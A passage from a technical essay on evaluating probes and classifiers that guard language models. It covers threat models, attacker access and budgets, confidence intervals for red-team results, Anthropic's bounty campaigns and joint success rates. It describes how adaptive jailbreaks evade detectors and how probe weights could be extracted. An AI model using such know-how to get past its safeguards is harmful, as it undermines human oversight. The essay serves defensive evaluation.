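Many real attackers would fall between these rows. *Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) defines an intermediate level at which the attacker knows the complete training process but not the resulting weights. The attacker described earlier, who trains a copy of the detector as a substitute, is at this level. This level applies when a company has published how it builds its probes but kept the trained probes private.

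An attacker's ability to build a good substitute probe depends on their access to the model, because they need the activation h to calculate a linear probe's score. If the guarded model is open, they can compute h and train a close copy of the probe, but if it is secret, they must use a different model, whose activations may be arranged quite differently. Stolen probe weights are also of limited use to someone who cannot run the model to compute h.

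### The case for assuming a knowledgeable attacker

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learns everything about it except the key. Designs are hard to keep secret, because many people must work with them, and expensive to replace once they leak. Carlini and Athalye's group applies the principle to machine learning, and *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) cites it as a reason to assume that attackers know the details of its text detector.

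The principle still allows a secret key. Carlini, Athalye and their colleagues accept a secret if the developer can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Random numbers that the system generates anew for each input meet both conditions.

A probe's weights are a poor key by these standards. Linear probes are usually trained with logistic regression and a small penalty on large weights. This has exactly one best solution, so retraining on the same data produces essentially the same weights that leaked. To get a different probe, the developer must change the data, the layers or the method. The weights may also be extractable, because each exact score gives one equation in the unknown weights, and an attacker who can compute the activations could eventually solve for them. An attacker who sees only whether a request was blocked learns much less,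 but still learns something about the weights.

A company that hosts its probe can object that this attacker is unrealistic, because its customers can only send text and never see weights, gradients or scores. The title of a 2023 paper by Apruzzese and colleagues, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, expresses a similar objection; the paper is cited in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025). An earlier version of Anthropic's safety policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), also called for tests of attackers with "realistic access levels and resources".

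Most attackers today don't have a copy of the detector, but a company cannot count on keeping it secret. A linear probe on one layer of Llama-3.3-70B is only 8,193 numbers, or a file of about 33 kilobytes. One employee or intruder could copy it quickly, and the company might never find out.

Attackers may also succeed without knowing the secret. Bailey's group found that attacks designed against one monitor sometimes worked on another, but those monitors all read the same model, and attacks often fail to transfer between different models. When Nasr's team tested MELON, their attacks often succeeded without full knowledge of the defense, though full knowledge raised the success rate further. The team also got past Data Sentinel, which relies on a hidden key, in every case they tried. Neither defense is a probe, so the size of the effect may differ for probes, but both results suggest that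 developers should measure how much secrecy helps before relying on it.

The strongest reason for full-access tests, even if nothing ever leaks, is that a developer wants to know whether any harmful request gets past the probe, and an attacker with little feedback may miss one that does. Carlini and Athalye's group illustrate this with a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, but a well-informed search may find it directly. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) likewise argues that full-access tests are popular because they permit the strongest attacks and so measure robustness most accurately.

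An attacker with full access can send anything a customer can, so a probe that withstands every full-access attack also withstands every attack by a customer. Zhang's team report that their detector flagged 85% of attacks by a full-access attacker on Vicuna-7B, a small open model. If no stronger attack exists, the detector would also flag at least 85% of attacks on that model by customers who can only send text. The 85% figure alone doesn't show whether a stronger attack exists.

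### What a full-access failure leaves open

A detector's failure against attackers with full access doesn't establish how often it would fail in a hosted service. Zhang's team found that HiddenDetect, a published activation detector, missed nearly all the full-access attacks on two small open models. Attackers who have both the model and the detector can therefore evade it, but a customer without gradients or scores could succeed far less often.

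A probe failure that depends on altered embeddings shows that some internal state of the model leads to a harmful answer without triggering the probe, but there may be no text that produces that state. In the study by Bailey's group, embedding attacks evaded the probes more completely than text attacks did. The two kinds of attack also differed in goal and feedback, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the input type.

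A test of the probe alone leaves out any other safeguards a hosted service has. A developer who wants to argue that a full-access failure doesn't matter in practice should therefore run a second test on the deployed system, giving the attacker a customer's access and full knowledge of the design. If this attacker also succeeds, secrecy wasn't protecting the service. If the attacker fails, the developer has evidence that restricting access helps, but the protection depends on the restrictions staying in place.

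### Three deployments

Suppose first that someone downloads a model whose weights are public and runs it themselves. The probe is separate code, so this person can leave it out. An evasion test is uninformative here, whatever level of access it assumes, because there is no probe to evade. A developer who releases a model's weights should not count a probe as a safeguard against people who run the model themselves.

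The same model may also run on a company's servers with a probe that customers cannot remove, but they can still download an identical copy of the model and compute the same activations. To be informative, the test should give the attacker full access to the model and at least the recipe for the detector, so that they can build a substitute. If the company has published the probe itself, the attacker should have that too.

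Much of the research on activation detectors uses open-weight models, because outsiders can inspect them. Bailey's main experiments on harmful requests used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and Zhang's adaptive tests used Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B. These experiments test a detection method that someone might use in a service, so their results don't describe the risk from people who run those models at home.

In a hosted service that keeps its model and probe secret but visibly blocks flagged requests, the customer sends text and receives either an answer or a block. In Nasr's terms, this is generation-only access to the model, plus a verdict from the detector. The evaluator should reproduce the details of that verdict, because they affect how much the customer learns. The customer learns more if the service shows a special message when the probe fires, since they can then tell a block from the model's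 own refusal. A detector that stops an answer partway also reveals roughly where it fired.

A test with exactly this feedback is the best guide to what customers can do now, and a full-access test shows how much the detector's security depends on secrecy. Static attacks can reveal weaknesses but can't show that a detector is secure. In July 2026, Timm's group tried 1,000 randomly combined jailbreaks on four hosted models and found 63 universal ones for Grok 4.5, 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. They tested whole services, so the results can't be attributed to any particular probe. They also excluded attacks that adapt to the target, and they warn that passing doesn't guarantee security. The warning is sensible, because in February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against "the best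 defended systems".

In the third deployment, the service answers immediately, flags suspicious exchanges silently and closes accounts after a review. A customer who wants one harmful answer gets it before anyone reviews the exchange, so recall doesn't measure how often the detector prevents this. The detector can only stop people who need to come back. If it flags 30% of harmful exchanges, each independently of the others, and every flag leads to a ban, a customer who needs ten answers has a 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, chance of avoiding every flag. But real exchanges are not independent, because a method that evades the probe once will probably do so again, so the customer's chance may be much higher.

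Silent flagging also makes it hard for the attacker to learn from failure, because a ban after fifty requests doesn't reveal which of them caused it. A test that returns a score after each attempt would exaggerate what this attacker can learn from the service. A more informative test lets the attacker prepare on a substitute system, using everything they know about the design, and then send the finished requests to the real system without feedback. The evaluator must also state whether a banned attacker can open another account, since each new account gives them another chance to experiment.

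### What official guidance asks for

AISI, a British government body, published its guidance, *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, in February 2025. Its five steps for developers are to state what the safeguards must achieve, describe the safeguards, gather evidence that they work, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. In May, AISI published an example safety case, which is a structured argument that a set of safeguards is adequate.

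The threat model belongs in the first step of testing. AISI suggests turning a rule for users, such as a ban on using the model for cyberattacks, into a requirement that the safeguards prevent such use. AISI also considers it valuable for the developer to state which attackers the requirement covers and what it assumes about them. Carlini and Athalye's group is stricter, requiring the threat model to specify the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities and to assume that the attacker knows how the defense works.

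AISI distinguishes between system safeguards, which stop people with access from getting a model to behave harmfully, and access safeguards, which keep attackers from having access at all. The same probe can act as a system safeguard by blocking answers and support an access safeguard when its flags lead to bans. The developer needs separate evidence for each use, because the attacker's feedback and realistic goals differ between them.

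AISI also accepts that developers need not share every commercially sensitive detail with every party. This is compatible with Kerckhoffs's principle as long as the testers get the details. Nasr's group recommend that human testers inside AI companies know about every defense in the system.

NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary guidelines from the US national standards agency, attributes misuse risk partly to attackers' motives, resources and constraints. According to the draft, these are hard to reproduce because a developer may lack the time, infrastructure or expertise of a real attacker, and because acting out some attacks would be dangerous or unethical. NIST adds that few techniques exist for judging safeguards under real-world conditions.

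Neither document prescribes wording for a probe's threat model. For the service that blocks visibly, it might read: "The attacker wants one method that gets unflagged harmful answers to more than 75% of a fixed list of questions about biological weapons. They know the probe's design and training method, but not its weights, training data or threshold. They can send text over several turns but cannot prefill answers, and they see only the answer or a block."

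This wording covers neither embedding attacks nor a customer who needs a single answer. It also limits the claim to the current product. If the company later returns token probabilities or allows prefilled answers, attackers will have access that the test withheld, and the company will need to test the probe again.

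## Stating the attacker's budget and reading a failed search

The threat model above for a service that blocks visibly leaves out how many messages the attacker may send. It covers both someone who gives up after ten messages and someone who sends half a million, and a probe that stops the first may fail against the second.

Readers can interpret a success rate only if they know the attacker's budget, meaning the effort and resources the attacker used. Suppose an attacker gets unflagged harmful answers to 5% of a list of questions. If they tried each question once, the detector may be weak, because more tries would probably raise the figure. If a team of specialists worked on each question for a month, the same 5% is a fairly good result for the detector. Missing budgets may also explain some of the disagreement about how easy models are to break. Xander Davies of AISI observes in his talk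 *State of Jailbreaks* that breaking them looks very easy on social media and may look really hard in some companies' papers.

### What attackers spend

No single unit covers everything an attacker spends, so an evaluator should record several.

| Unit | What to record | Common source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Every message to the defended system, including failures | Ordinary use of the same account inflates the total |
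| Attempts per question | The number of tries at each harmful question | An average hides questions that got far more tries than others |
| Computation | GPU-hours or arithmetic operations on the attacker's own machines | An hour on one chip can be worth many on another |
| Money | Query fees, rented hardware and wages | Evaluators often leave out wages |
| Person-hours | Time spent designing the attack as well as running it | People misremember their hours |
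| Expertise | Experience with jailbreaks and with the harmful subject | "Expert" has no agreed meaning |

These units can give opposite impressions of the same attack. AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* describes an automated attack that AISI announced in February 2026. It took about $330 and 660,000 queries against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, and about $210 and 800,000 queries against OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. The technique took months to develop, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with AISI's help. The accounts were also exempt from bans. On a standard account, repeated flags would probably have ended the attack early. A report that gives only the dollar figure makes the attack look available to anyone, while one that gives only the development time hides how cheaply someone with the finished program could run it again.

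Expertise is the hardest part of an attacker's budget to measure, but it can matter more than the number of attempts. In the random search by Timm and colleagues, 6.3% of the combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 1.8% were for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of 500 further combinations guided by experts, 77% were universal jailbreaks for Grok and 46% were for Gemini. Knowing which techniques to combine therefore made each attempt about 12 times as likely to succeed on Grok and 26 times as likely on Gemini, a difference that would not appear in a report that counted only attempts.

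### From one attempt to a hundred

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

P(n) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p = 1%, the chance of at least one success is 9.6% after 10 attempts, 63% after 100 and 99.3% after 500. Two evaluators could therefore correctly report success rates of 1% and 63% for the same detector, if one measures success per attempt and the other measures it over 100 attempts.

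Rules that require an attack to work reliably can exclude attacks of this kind. OpenAI's public safety bounty accepts a report of a hijacked AI agent only if the behaviour recurs at least half the time, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026). This makes sense for a bounty because staff must be able to confirm each report. But an attack that works once in a hundred tries fails the rule, even though an attacker who can repeat it 100 times has a better-than-even chance of succeeding at least once.

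Real attempts are not independent, so the formula is only a starting point. One reason is that some questions are harder than others. Suppose the chance per attempt is 2% for half the questions and zero for the rest. The average is still 1%, but after 100 attempts at each question the attacker can expect answers to

0.5 × (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) = 43%

of them instead of 63%. In the extreme case, one question in a hundred always gets an answer and the others never do, and the success rate stays at 1% however often the attacker tries. Differences between questions can only lower the result, because P(n) rises more and more slowly as p increases.

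Learning has the opposite effect. An attacker may fail 300 times while working out what the detector misses, then succeed on almost every later attempt. Their success rate up to and including the first success is one in 301, which is far too low as an estimate for the next attempt. The service can also react. If it closes an account after 20 flags, an attacker with one account may never reach attempt 100.

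An evaluator cannot tell in advance which of these effects will dominate, so the safest course is to make the repeated attempts and count the successes. Comparing that count with the formula's result then shows how far the attempts depart from independence.

### Plotting success against budget

A curve is more useful than a single rate. Let F(b) be the share of questions for which the attacker has obtained at least one unflagged harmful answer after spending b on each. Two invented detectors show what a single point would hide:

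| Queries per question | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 2% |
| 100 | 11% | 15% |
| 10,000 | 12% | 60% |

A test that stopped at ten queries would favour detector B, and a longer one would favour A. If the service bans most attackers within ten queries, B may still be the better choice.

The evaluator should draw a separate curve for each main unit of budget, such as queries or person-hours, and for each type of attacker. A logarithmic scale helps because budgets range from one query to nearly a million. If a curve is still rising when the test ends, its last value is a lower limit on what a longer test would find. A flat curve is more encouraging, but it may only mean that the attackers ran out of ideas.

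Human tests are also harder to interpret because people stop at different times. Suppose ten red-teamers (people a developer asks to attack its system) test a detector. One finds a jailbreak after 10 hours, five give up at 20 hours, and one of the remaining four finds a jailbreak at 30 hours. The simple success rate is 20%, but this treats the five who left at 20 hours as if they had worked for 30.

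The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use for patients who leave a trial early, corrects for this. At 10 hours, nine of ten people had not found a jailbreak. At 30 hours, three of the four people still working had not found one. The estimated chance of not finding one within 30 hours is 9/10 × 3/4 = 67.5%, so the estimated chance of success is 32.5%. The method assumes that those who left were as likely to succeed as those who stayed, which may be wrong if the weakest attackers gave up first.

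The average time to a discovery is a poor substitute for this curve. In the example, the average is 20 hours, but it leaves out the eight of ten people who never found anything.

### Whether to limit the budget

Nasr and colleagues place no artificial limit on the attacker's computation because they want to know whether a defense works, not how hard it is to break. They accept defenses that depend on computational difficulty, as encryption does, if breaking them would take more computation than current technology can deliver. They don't consider a defense secure in this sense if a GPU cluster can break it in 24 hours. The cost of renting that cluster would hardly stop someone who wants to build a weapon.

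Companies that deploy detectors usually measure how much effort an attack takes. Anthropic argues that the few jailbreaks that get past its classifiers take far more effort to find than they would if the classifiers weren't there. The extra effort slows attackers down, which gives the company time to investigate accounts that repeatedly set off the detector and to fix the weakness. It also deters some attackers, especially those with little skill or commitment.

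The two positions support different claims. A test with unlimited computation can refute, with a single success, the claim that no attacker within the threat model can get past the detector. If the attack fails, the claim remains unproven, since Nasr's group points out that a test can only fail to show that a defense is broken. A test with a fixed budget can support a narrower claim, for example that people who spend up to 50 hours and 5,000 queries rarely succeed. AISI's attack refutes the broad claim for Anthropic's classifiers, but a narrow one could still be true. AISI notes that Anthropic designed them to resist less skilled attackers, who may have smaller query budgets and less time to develop attacks.

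Counting effort is less justified for universal jailbreaks, because others can copy them. If finding one takes $10,000 of labour and 1,000 people then use it, the cost is $10 each. The effort of finding it still matters if the company can find and block the jailbreak before it spreads. Attackers who must start again with every question pay the cost each time, so it deters them more.

A reasonable compromise is to limit attackers only in ways the company can enforce. It can't control how much computation attackers use on their own machines, so a test should not restrict this. It can limit queries by closing accounts, so a test may cap queries too, if the service really applies that limit and the evaluator allows for attackers with several accounts.

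### Anthropic's campaigns

Anthropic ran the largest published tests that count human effort against deployed or near-deployed classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a bounty programme that ran for about two months. From 800 applicants, the team invited 405 people, including experienced red-teamers and academics, to attack a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The prototype used separate language models as classifiers rather than a probe, and it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

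Participants had to find one method that got answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team described the architecture to them and offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions the method answered. For most of the programme, participants could submit once, learn which answers had passed, and try once more. An answer passed if an automated grader found in it at least half as much relevant detail as in answers from a model without safeguards.

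The team counted 183 participants as active, meaning they had made at least 15 queries and the classifiers had blocked them at least three times. To estimate their hours, the team divided the usage logs into fixed blocks of time, counted the blocks in which each person used the system, and calibrated the total against a paid survey. The result was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The survey relied on people's own accounts of their time, so the estimate may be too high.

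None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions at half detail, but nine answered more than six. When the team required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report answered more than five, and no participant answered more than six even across all their reports. The conclusion that nobody found a universal jailbreak depends partly on how "universal" is defined, since a report that answered eight of the ten questions at half detail would pass the 75% rule Timm's group uses.

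In February 2025, Anthropic opened an improved version to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it and had more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak and another with a method that Anthropic considered borderline. Anthropic paid the four $55,000 in total. If the demonstration had lasted only five days, Anthropic would have reported that no one had succeeded.

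The demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker could find out only by following the answer's instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged throughout the week.

Anthropic then moved to an invitation-only programme on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, which it announced in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. *Constitutional Classifiers++* compares four systems that red-teamers attacked, and only the last includes a probe. Participants again looked for a single method, this time for eight questions, with maximum bounties between $25,000 and $35,000.

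Cunningham and colleagues define a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that answers at least six of the eight questions, each with at least half the rubric score of an unguarded model. Six of eight is exactly 75%, so this threshold is slightly lower than the one Timm's group sets for a universal jailbreak. Their main measure is the number of high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand queries. The intervals in the last column are not from the paper; their derivation is in the next part.

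| System | Guarded model | Vulnerabilities / queries | Per thousand queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 / 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.0100–0.0320 |
| Single classifier for the whole exchange | Claude Opus 4 | 2 / 226,000 | 0.0088 | 0.0011–0.0320 |
| Two-stage system without a probe | Claude Opus 4 | 5 / 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.0029–0.0205 |
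| Two-stage system with a probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 / 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001–0.0281 |

The query totals include only users whom the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time, because some participants may have used their free access for other purposes.

The reported hours are harder to compare. Four attacks got the system with separate classifiers to answer all eight questions, and their discoverers reported spending 27 hours on average. The only such attack on the single classifier took 100 hours. For the two-stage systems, the available times are for high-risk vulnerabilities that did not yield answers to all eight questions. These took an average of 33 hours to find in the system without the probe, and the only one found in the system with the probe took 30 hours. None of these figures include time spent by people who found nothing. Cunningham's group also estimates that red-teamers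 spent a total of 1,736 hours on the system with the probe.

### Intervals for a handful of discoveries

A count of one or two could easily have been different by luck. When successes are rare and queries numerous, the count X approximately follows a Poisson distribution with some mean μ:

P(X = k) = e^(−μ) μᵏ / k!

The usual exact 95% interval consists of every μ that is reasonably compatible with the observed count. At its lower limit, a count at least as high as the observed one has a probability of 2.5%. At its upper limit, a count at least as low has a probability of 2.5%. For a single discovery, the limits solve

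1 − e^(−μ) = 0.025, so μ = 0.0253

e^(−μ) (1 + μ) = 0.025, so μ = 5.57

Dividing by 198 gives limits of 0.0001 and 0.028 vulnerabilities per thousand queries. For 13 discoveries, the same method gives limits of 6.92 and 22.2, and dividing by 695 gives 0.010 and 0.032 vulnerabilities per thousand queries.

The interval for the system with the probe is wide enough to include the rate measured for the system with separate classifiers. One discovery in 1,736 hours is compatible with a true average anywhere from one per 310 hours to one per 69,000.

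A direct comparison is better than checking whether the intervals overlap, because two systems with overlapping intervals can still differ in robustness. The campaigns against the oldest and newest systems produced 14 discoveries in 893,000 queries, and 22% of those queries went to the newest system. If both systems were equally vulnerable, each discovery would have a 22% chance of coming from the newest, and the chance that it would account for at most one of the 14 would be about 15%.

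The data therefore suggest an improvement but don't establish one. More testing would help. If the newest system yielded three discoveries in 594,000 queries, its discovery rate would be unchanged, but the corresponding chance would fall to about 2%.

Even these calculations are too optimistic, because they treat discoveries as independent. A red-teamer who finds one weakness may use it for several reports. If three people found most of the 13 vulnerabilities, the evidence is closer to three independent events than to 13, and the true interval is wider.

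The campaigns also differed in ways that the intervals don't account for. For both two-stage systems, Cunningham's group replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and shifted payments towards more universal attacks. It also gave red-teamers the old questions and grading criteria for practice. These changes probably made the attackers more effective, which would mean the newer systems are better than the figures suggest, but the new questions could have been harder to get answered. The guarded model also changed. Cunningham and colleagues argue that this made little difference to the comparison of the two oldest systems, because earlier work had found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers.

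### When the search finds nothing

The calculation for zero successes is simpler. If the true success rate is p, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 40, the upper bound on the attacker's success rate is 7.2%. A test with no successes in 40 attempts is therefore compatible with a detector that fails about one time in 14. An attacker would have a better-than-even chance of beating that detector within ten independent attempts. For large n, the bound is close to 3/n, and getting it below 1% takes 299 attempts without a success.

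The bound applies only to attempts like those in the test. Forty queries in which one person refines a single idea are much closer to one attempt than to 40. More importantly, a sample from one group of attackers gives no bound for a more capable group. In the bounty campaign against the two-stage system without a probe, no participant found a method that got the system to answer all eight questions. By the same calculation, the rate at which comparable participants would find one was probably below 0.0053 per thousand queries. Yet Cunningham and colleagues report that expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for that system, using substantial effort and automated tools.

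For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, none of the 1,000 random combinations was a universal jailbreak, which gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the share of combinations that are. Timm's group counted more than 100 million possible combinations, so if the sample was representative, as many as 300,000 could be universal jailbreaks even though the test found none. None of the 500 expert-guided combinations was a universal jailbreak either, which makes so high a number less plausible.

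*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) also reports the results as costs. Finding one universal jailbreak with FAR.AI's tools cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For the two models with no successes, the cost is given as above $14,200. This is the right way to report a failed search, because it sets a lower limit and leaves open how much more an attacker would have to spend. FAR.AI cautions that the figures are a rough measure of difficulty for someone with its tools, not a market price. A later success by other means would not contradict them, and AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* mentions a universal jailbreak that got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol.

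A report of a failed search could read like this, with invented numbers: "Forty red-teamers with prior jailbreak experience worked separately for 50 hours each, with up to 5,000 queries and full knowledge of the design. None found a universal jailbreak. With 95% confidence, fewer than 7.2% of comparable attackers would find one on the same budget."

That would be a good result against one attacker, but a public service faces many. If 100 comparable people tried independently, each with a 7.2% chance, there would be a 99.9% chance that at least one would succeed, and anyone who succeeded could publish the method.

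## Scoring the whole defense

Any success rate also depends on what the evaluator counts as a success. Some studies count every harmful answer, others count every input that a detector misses, and others count each time an attacker gets past one component of a larger system. An attacker who achieves only one of these may still get nothing useful.

Joint success is a stricter measure. In a single attempt, the attacker must obtain an answer that is harmful and useful for their purpose, and every safeguard must let it through. For attempt i, let hᵢ be 1 if the answer is usefully harmful and 0 otherwise, and let fᵢ be 1 if any detector flags the attempt and 0 otherwise. Over n attempts, the joint success rate is

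J = (1/n) × Σ hᵢ(1 − fᵢ)

The average of hᵢ alone is the attack success rate, which doesn't account for the detectors. The evasion rate is the average of 1 − fᵢ, and it counts every unflagged attempt, whatever the model answered. With a single detector and only harmful requests, the evasion rate equals one minus recall. The model's refusals need no separate term because a refusal makes hᵢ zero.

Three invented attacks show how far these measures can diverge:

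| Attack | Harmful answer | Unflagged | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2% | 95% | 1% |
| Y | 90% | 3% | 0% |
| Z | 40% | 45% | 30% |

An attack beats the whole defense only if it evades the detector and gets a harmful answer from the model in the same attempt. Attack X evades the detector almost every time, but the model rarely gives it a useful answer. Attack Y gets harmful answers in most attempts, but the detector catches all of them. Attack Z ranks second on both measures and is by far the most dangerous of the three, because it most often does both at once.

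An attack succeeds only if the same attempt gets a harmful answer and passes the detector. Suppose an attacker asks a question twice. In one attempt, the model gives a harmful answer but the detector blocks it. In the other, the detector flags nothing but the model refuses. An evaluator who checks each condition separately across attempts would record a breach, even though the attacker never received a harmful answer.

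The judge must also compare the answer with what the attacker originally wanted to know, because rewording a request can make it harmless. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) applied this criterion to whole safeguard pipelines and got harmful answers past one that the best standard attack had failed to beat.

A harmful answer counts as a breach unless the detector catches it in time. A detector that reads the answer as the model writes it may fire after the user has received most of the text. In tests on stored jailbreaks, Cunningham and colleagues graded the complete answer but treated the attack as stopped if the classifier fired at any point, and they acknowledge that this may underestimate the attacker's success. It is more accurate to cut each answer off where the service would have stopped it and grade only the text the user would have received. If the service silently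 flags answers without stopping them, the evaluator should report flagged harmful answers separately and not count them as prevented.

### Why two separate rates are not enough

In their evaluation of Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK), Zhang and colleagues calculate joint success from the attack success rate and recall, two numbers that many studies already report. Their results show the uses and limits of this shortcut.

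MTK is an anomaly detector that reads every layer of the model. It stores the activations of 800 benign and 800 malicious reference prompts. At each layer, it ranks all 1,600 by how close their activations are to a new prompt's, then averages the ranks of the ten closest benign prompts. The average is low if the nearest reference prompts are mostly benign and higher if malicious ones come first. MTK flags the prompt if its sequence of averages, one per layer, looks unusual compared with those of benign prompts. Zhang's group expects a jailbreak to resemble malicious prompts at some layers and benign ones at later layers, because it surrounds a harmful request with text that gets the model to comply.

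The group compared MTK with four older detectors. HiddenDetect measures how closely a prompt's activations match a direction associated with refusals. SaP marks out a region of safe activations at one layer and flags anything outside it. HSF applies a small neural network to the last layer's activations. GradSafe examines the gradients, not the activations, that a prompt produces in certain parts of the model.

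Zhang's team gave the attacker full access and adapted an attack to each detector. Each test used 500 attacks and 500 benign prompts, with a threshold chosen to flag 5% of 200 benign calibration prompts. The team calculated joint success as the attack success rate multiplied by one minus recall. The last column below, which is not from the paper, gives the range of joint success rates possible given the attack success rate and recall.

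| Model and detector | Attack success | Recall | False positive rate | Joint success as reported | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, HiddenDetect | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.78 | 0.77–0.81 |
| Llama-2, SaP | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Llama-2, HSF | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.39–0.67 |
| Llama-2, GradSafe | 0.57 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.45–0.57 |
| Llama-2, MTK | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0–0.24 |
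| Vicuna, HiddenDetect | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Vicuna, SaP | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Vicuna, HSF | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Vicuna, GradSafe | 0.81 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Vicuna, MTK | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.03–0.15 |

The older detectors did very badly. On Llama-2, HiddenDetect flagged 9% of benign prompts but only 4% of attacks designed to evade it. It had caught 83% of attacks from a non-adaptive version of the same attack method.

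For MTK on Llama-2, the calculation is 0.72 × (1 − 0.76) = 0.72 × 0.24 = 0.17. This is correct only if the detector flags successful and failed attacks equally often. Out of 100 attacks, 72 got a harmful answer and MTK flagged 76, but many arrangements fit those totals:

| Arrangement | Harmful, unflagged | Harmful, flagged | Not harmful, unflagged | Not harmful, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every unflagged attack succeeds | 24 | 48 | 0 | 28 |
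| Flags are independent of success | 17.3 | 54.7 | 6.7 | 21.3 |
| Every unflagged attack fails | 0 | 72 | 24 | 4 |

The true joint success rate could therefore be anything from 0 to 0.24. In general, if A is the attack success rate and R is recall over all attacks,

max(0, A − R) ≤ J ≤ min(A, 1 − R)

The upper limit holds because jointly successful attacks must be both harmful and unflagged, so they cannot outnumber either the harmful attacks or the unflagged ones. The lower limit holds because flags cover a share R of the attacks, so even if every flag lands on a harmful answer, a share of at least A − R remains harmful and unflagged.

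The product could be too low or too high, and it is hard to guess which. A detector such as HiddenDetect looks for signs that the model is about to refuse. An attack that suppresses those signs may stop the model from refusing and also evade the detector, which would make the product too low. If an attack evades a detector mainly when it garbles the request, most unflagged attempts will fail, and the product is too high.

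If recall covers only the successful attacks, 1 − R is the share of those attacks that go unflagged, so the product is exactly the joint success rate and the bounds don't apply. Zhang and colleagues do not state which recall they used, but their further tests of MTK suggest that it covers all attacks. In six settings, they report an attack success rate of 0.00 and a recall of 1.00. With no successful attacks, recall over successful attacks would be zero divided by zero. Rounding could hide one or two successes in each setting, but recall over all attacks is the more natural reading.

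Despite this problem, the table still shows that MTK does better than the older detectors. The highest possible joint success rate against MTK is 0.24 on Llama-2 and 0.15 on Vicuna, while the lowest possible rates against any older detector are 0.39 and 0.81. The exact rate against MTK is less certain. Zhang's group chose the row for each detector by its attack success rate, and another of their settings for MTK on Llama-2 had an attack success rate of 0.38 and a recall of 0.52. Multiplying the attack success rate by the miss rate of 0.48 gives 0.18, close to the published 0.17, but the true joint rate for that setting could be as high as 0.38.

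An evaluator can remove the uncertainty with little extra work by counting the attempts that produced a harmful answer and no flag. After running 500 attacks and grading the answers, the evaluator already has a grade and the detector's verdict for each one. Publishing all four counts, as in the table of arrangements, would let readers check every rate.

### How the stages of a system combine

With several safeguards, joint success also depends on how the system combines their outputs. In the two-stage production system that Cunningham and colleagues describe, the verdict on an escalated exchange comes from a weighted average of the probe's output and that of the second classifier, which the team fine-tuned from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5:

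z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

Each z on the right is a logit, which σ converts to a score, so a positive logit corresponds to a score above 0.5. The system refuses the exchange if the averaged logit is above a second threshold.

Suppose the probe escalates exchanges with a logit above −2, and the system refuses those with an average above 0. The four invented exchanges below are all harmful.

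| Exchange | Probe logit | Classifier logit | Classifier alone | Complete system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | 6 | Refuses | Allows (not escalated) |
| B | −1 | 1 | Refuses | Allows (average −0.10) |
| C | 3 | −2 | Allows | Refuses (average 0.75) |
| D | −1 | 4 | Refuses | Refuses (average 1.25) |

With a threshold of 0, the classifier alone catches three of the four exchanges, but the system catches only two. Within the system, the classifier never runs on exchange A, and the probe's low logit outweighs the classifier's output on B. Testing only the classifier would overstate the system's robustness. Testing only the probe at the same threshold would understate it, because the probe catches only C.

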